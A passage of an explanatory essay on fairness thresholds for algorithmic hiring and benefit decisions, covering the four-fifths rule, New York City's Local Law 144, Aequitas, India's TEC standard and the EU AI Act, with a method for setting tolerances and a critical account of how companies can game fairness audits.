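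The Office of Legal Counsel would make each step harder for the worker. It would presume that ordinary requirements are job-related, require proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, and reject any alternative that costs the employer more. Its opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts. The Supreme Court has agreed to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case that could also affect employment law, as Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* explains.

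### Other ways to draw the line

Other rules and tools use similar ratios but attach different consequences to them.

| Design | What it measures | Who sets the line | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of selection rates | Federal agencies, at 0.8 | The employer has to justify its procedure |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Ratio of selection rates, or of the shares scoring above the median | Nobody | The employer publishes the ratios |
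| Aequitas | Ratios of error rates and other rates | The user, with a default range of 0.8 to 1.25 | The software reports pass or fail |
| India's TEC standard | Several fairness measures suited to the system | The assessor, after judging the system's risk | The system gets a fairness rating |

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor calculates the ratios each year by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with this law, although the figure may help a worker sue under a different law.

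Few employers have published audit reports. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 reports. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot easily check. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Requiring employers to publish is evidently not enough unless someone checks which employers the requirement covers.

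Aequitas, an open-source toolkit from the University of Chicago, by contrast marks every measure as a pass or fail. It divides each group's rate by that of a reference group and by default passes any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25. All three classifiers in the running example fail on false positives, with ratios of 3.0, 1.3 and 0.33, and pass on false negatives. The default extends the four-fifths rule from selection rates to error rates, where nobody has shown that 0.8 is the right limit. Users can change the default, but they may easily leave it alone because it resembles a legal standard. Because Aequitas is software, it has no compliance record to audit.

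In 2023, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a technical body of the Indian government, published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor first judges the risk of bias, then sets thresholds for the chosen measures, and then tests the system. This order makes sense because a film recommender and a medical test should not have the same tolerance for bias. But two systems with the same rating may have met different thresholds, so the rating means little unless the thresholds are reported with it.

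The EU's AI Act sets no maximum gap in error rates either. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, try to prevent and reduce them, and disclose the system's accuracy, including, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a more detailed standard on managing bias. Even a good standard is unlikely to set a single limit for loans, exams and cancer screening, so providers will still have to do much of the work of setting a tolerance.

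### Setting a tolerance

A defensible tolerance starts from how the errors affect people. Suppose the three example classifiers are used to detect benefit fraud, and a false positive stops an honest claimant's payments for a month.

1. **Convert the gap into people.** Classifier 1's four-point gap means 72 extra honest claimants in group B lose their payments, out of a population of 10,000. In an agency with a million claimants and the same proportions, it would be 7,200.
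2. **Estimate what each error costs.** Say that a false positive costs the claimant $800 in late fees and borrowing, and a missed fraud costs the public $2,000. These estimates will be rough, but a tolerance chosen without them still implies some view of the costs.
3. **Look for achievable alternatives.** Suppose a revised version of Classifier 1 lowers the false positive rate in B from 6% to 4%, but raises the false negative rate from 20% to 21% in both groups. It spares 36 honest claimants and misses ten more frauds. The benefit is $28,800 and the cost is $20,000, so a gap of four points is avoidable at a reasonable price and the tolerance should be tighter than that.
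4. **Set one limit on total harm and another on individual risk.** The reason for having both appears below.
5. **Write everything down before the test.** The record should name the groups, the true label, the cut-off, the measure, the tolerance, the test data and what happens if the classifier fails.

The comparison in step 3 depends on the ratio of the two costs. The revision has the lower total cost as long as a missed fraud costs less than 3.6 times as much as a false positive (36 divided by 10). If a missed fraud cost $5,000, the original version would have the lower total. An agency might still choose the revision, because the total doesn't reflect that the original's extra false positives all fall on one group.

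Suppose the agency decides that a disparity may harm at most 36 extra people in every 10,000. That limit permits a gap of two percentage points if the worse-off group is B (36 of 1,800 honest claimants) and half a point if it is A (36 of 7,200). For a group with only 50 honest claimants, the permitted gap would be 72 points. A limit on total harm therefore gives small groups almost no protection, so the agency also needs to cap the extra risk to each person, perhaps at two points in every group. A limit on DCP alone has the same weakness.

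The alternatives also show when a tolerance is unrealistic. If every available classifier has a gap of at least three points, a limit of two points rules them all out, and the agency must return to human decisions or make no decisions at all. The agency should then measure the gap in the human decisions too, because it may be larger.

### Passing a test without being fair

Once passing a fairness test is worth money, a company has a reason to look for the easiest way to pass. In *Fairness Hacking* (2024), Meding and Hagendorff distinguish two ways of doing this, switching the fairness measure and switching the attributes that define the groups.

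Yuan and Wang's audit of COMPAS shows how much the choice of measure can matter. With tolerances based on the four-fifths rule, COMPAS passed five of their tests and failed five, so a supplier could truthfully advertise only the passes. It failed on both error rates but passed on accuracy, with a two-point gap, and on calibration, with a three-point gap. Yuan and Wang left the verdict open on two more tests, which found differences in average risk scores of 1.6 and 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, because a limit of 0.2 has no obvious meaning on that scale.

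Merging groups can hide a failure just as well. In the agencies' hiring example, American Indians are hired at a rate of 45%, which fails the test, and Black applicants at 51%, which passes. If the two groups are the same size and the employer reports them as one, their joint rate is 48% and the ratio is exactly 0.8, which passes. The 1979 guidance also did not require employers to compare combinations of race and sex, so a procedure that rejected mainly Black women could pass the separate comparisons by race and by sex.

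The cut-off is another opportunity. Suppose test scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread and averages half a standard deviation apart.

| Cut-off | First group passing | Second group passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| Middle | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| High | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

An employer can use the low cut-off, pass the four-fifths rule and do most of the selecting at an interview. The guidelines partly prevent this because they apply the rule first to the whole selection process. Local Law 144 instead requires an audit of the tool, and when the tool produces a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If two groups of 1,000 applicants each have 500 people above the median, the published ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers and 160 of them come from one group, the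 ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.25.

A company can also choose which cases to show. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) presents a method for picking a subset of a company's real decisions that looks fair while staying as close as possible to the full data. The similarity makes the selection hard to detect, even for an auditor who can compare it with some of the original data.

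Developers can overstate a model's fairness without intending to. Black, Gillis and Hall warn in *D-hacking* (2024) that developers who try many models and keep one with a good fairness score may be keeping a lucky result. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true gap of seven points, and each is tested on a separate sample with a standard error of two points. The chance that at least one appears to meet a five-point tolerance is 97%. Retesting the chosen model on a sample that played no part in the choice would usually show that its gap exceeds the tolerance.

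The best protection is to have someone other than the developer choose the test data and to keep a complete record of every version tested, with each group's error rates.

### Fixed lines or case-by-case judgement

The case for a fixed threshold is mostly practical. The agencies defended the four-fifths rule in 1979 as easy to administer and as a way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. An employer can check its results against the threshold in advance, and two investigators will get the same answer from the same data. New York's experience suggests that without a threshold, employers may publish little and a bad result may have no direct consequence.

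Those who prefer judgement reply that the same number can mean different things in different cases. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European courts have assessed discrimination in context, without a consistent statistical threshold, and that a formula cannot replace that assessment. They still support using a common statistical measure as evidence, to give courts the same starting point.

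The Office of Legal Counsel makes a different objection, that the threat of liability leads employers to adjust results by race. In its main example, the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better on it, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. Any threshold for group outcomes creates this incentive to some degree. But the opinion overstates the problem by treating nearly every employment practice as having an adverse impact on some group, when under the guidelines, adverse impact generally means a substantial difference. Employers can also respond to a bad ratio by finding a test that predicts performance better, which helps applicants of every race.

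Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, draws the opposite conclusion from the same law. While she led the agency, it issued guidance explaining how existing rules on adverse impact apply to AI hiring tools (EEOC, 2023). In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. She considers disparate-impact law one of the few existing tools for checking this when even the employer cannot explain why the software rejected someone.

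The two sides disagree less than they seem to when crossing the line only triggers an inquiry. A fixed line works well for choosing which cases to examine, since a wrong result there only means that someone has to give an explanation. It works much worse for deciding guilt or banning a product, where a chance difference of one or two people could determine the outcome. A regulator can therefore fix the line and leave the consequence to judgement, provided that anyone who excuses a classifier above the line, or condemns one below it, has to publish their reasons.
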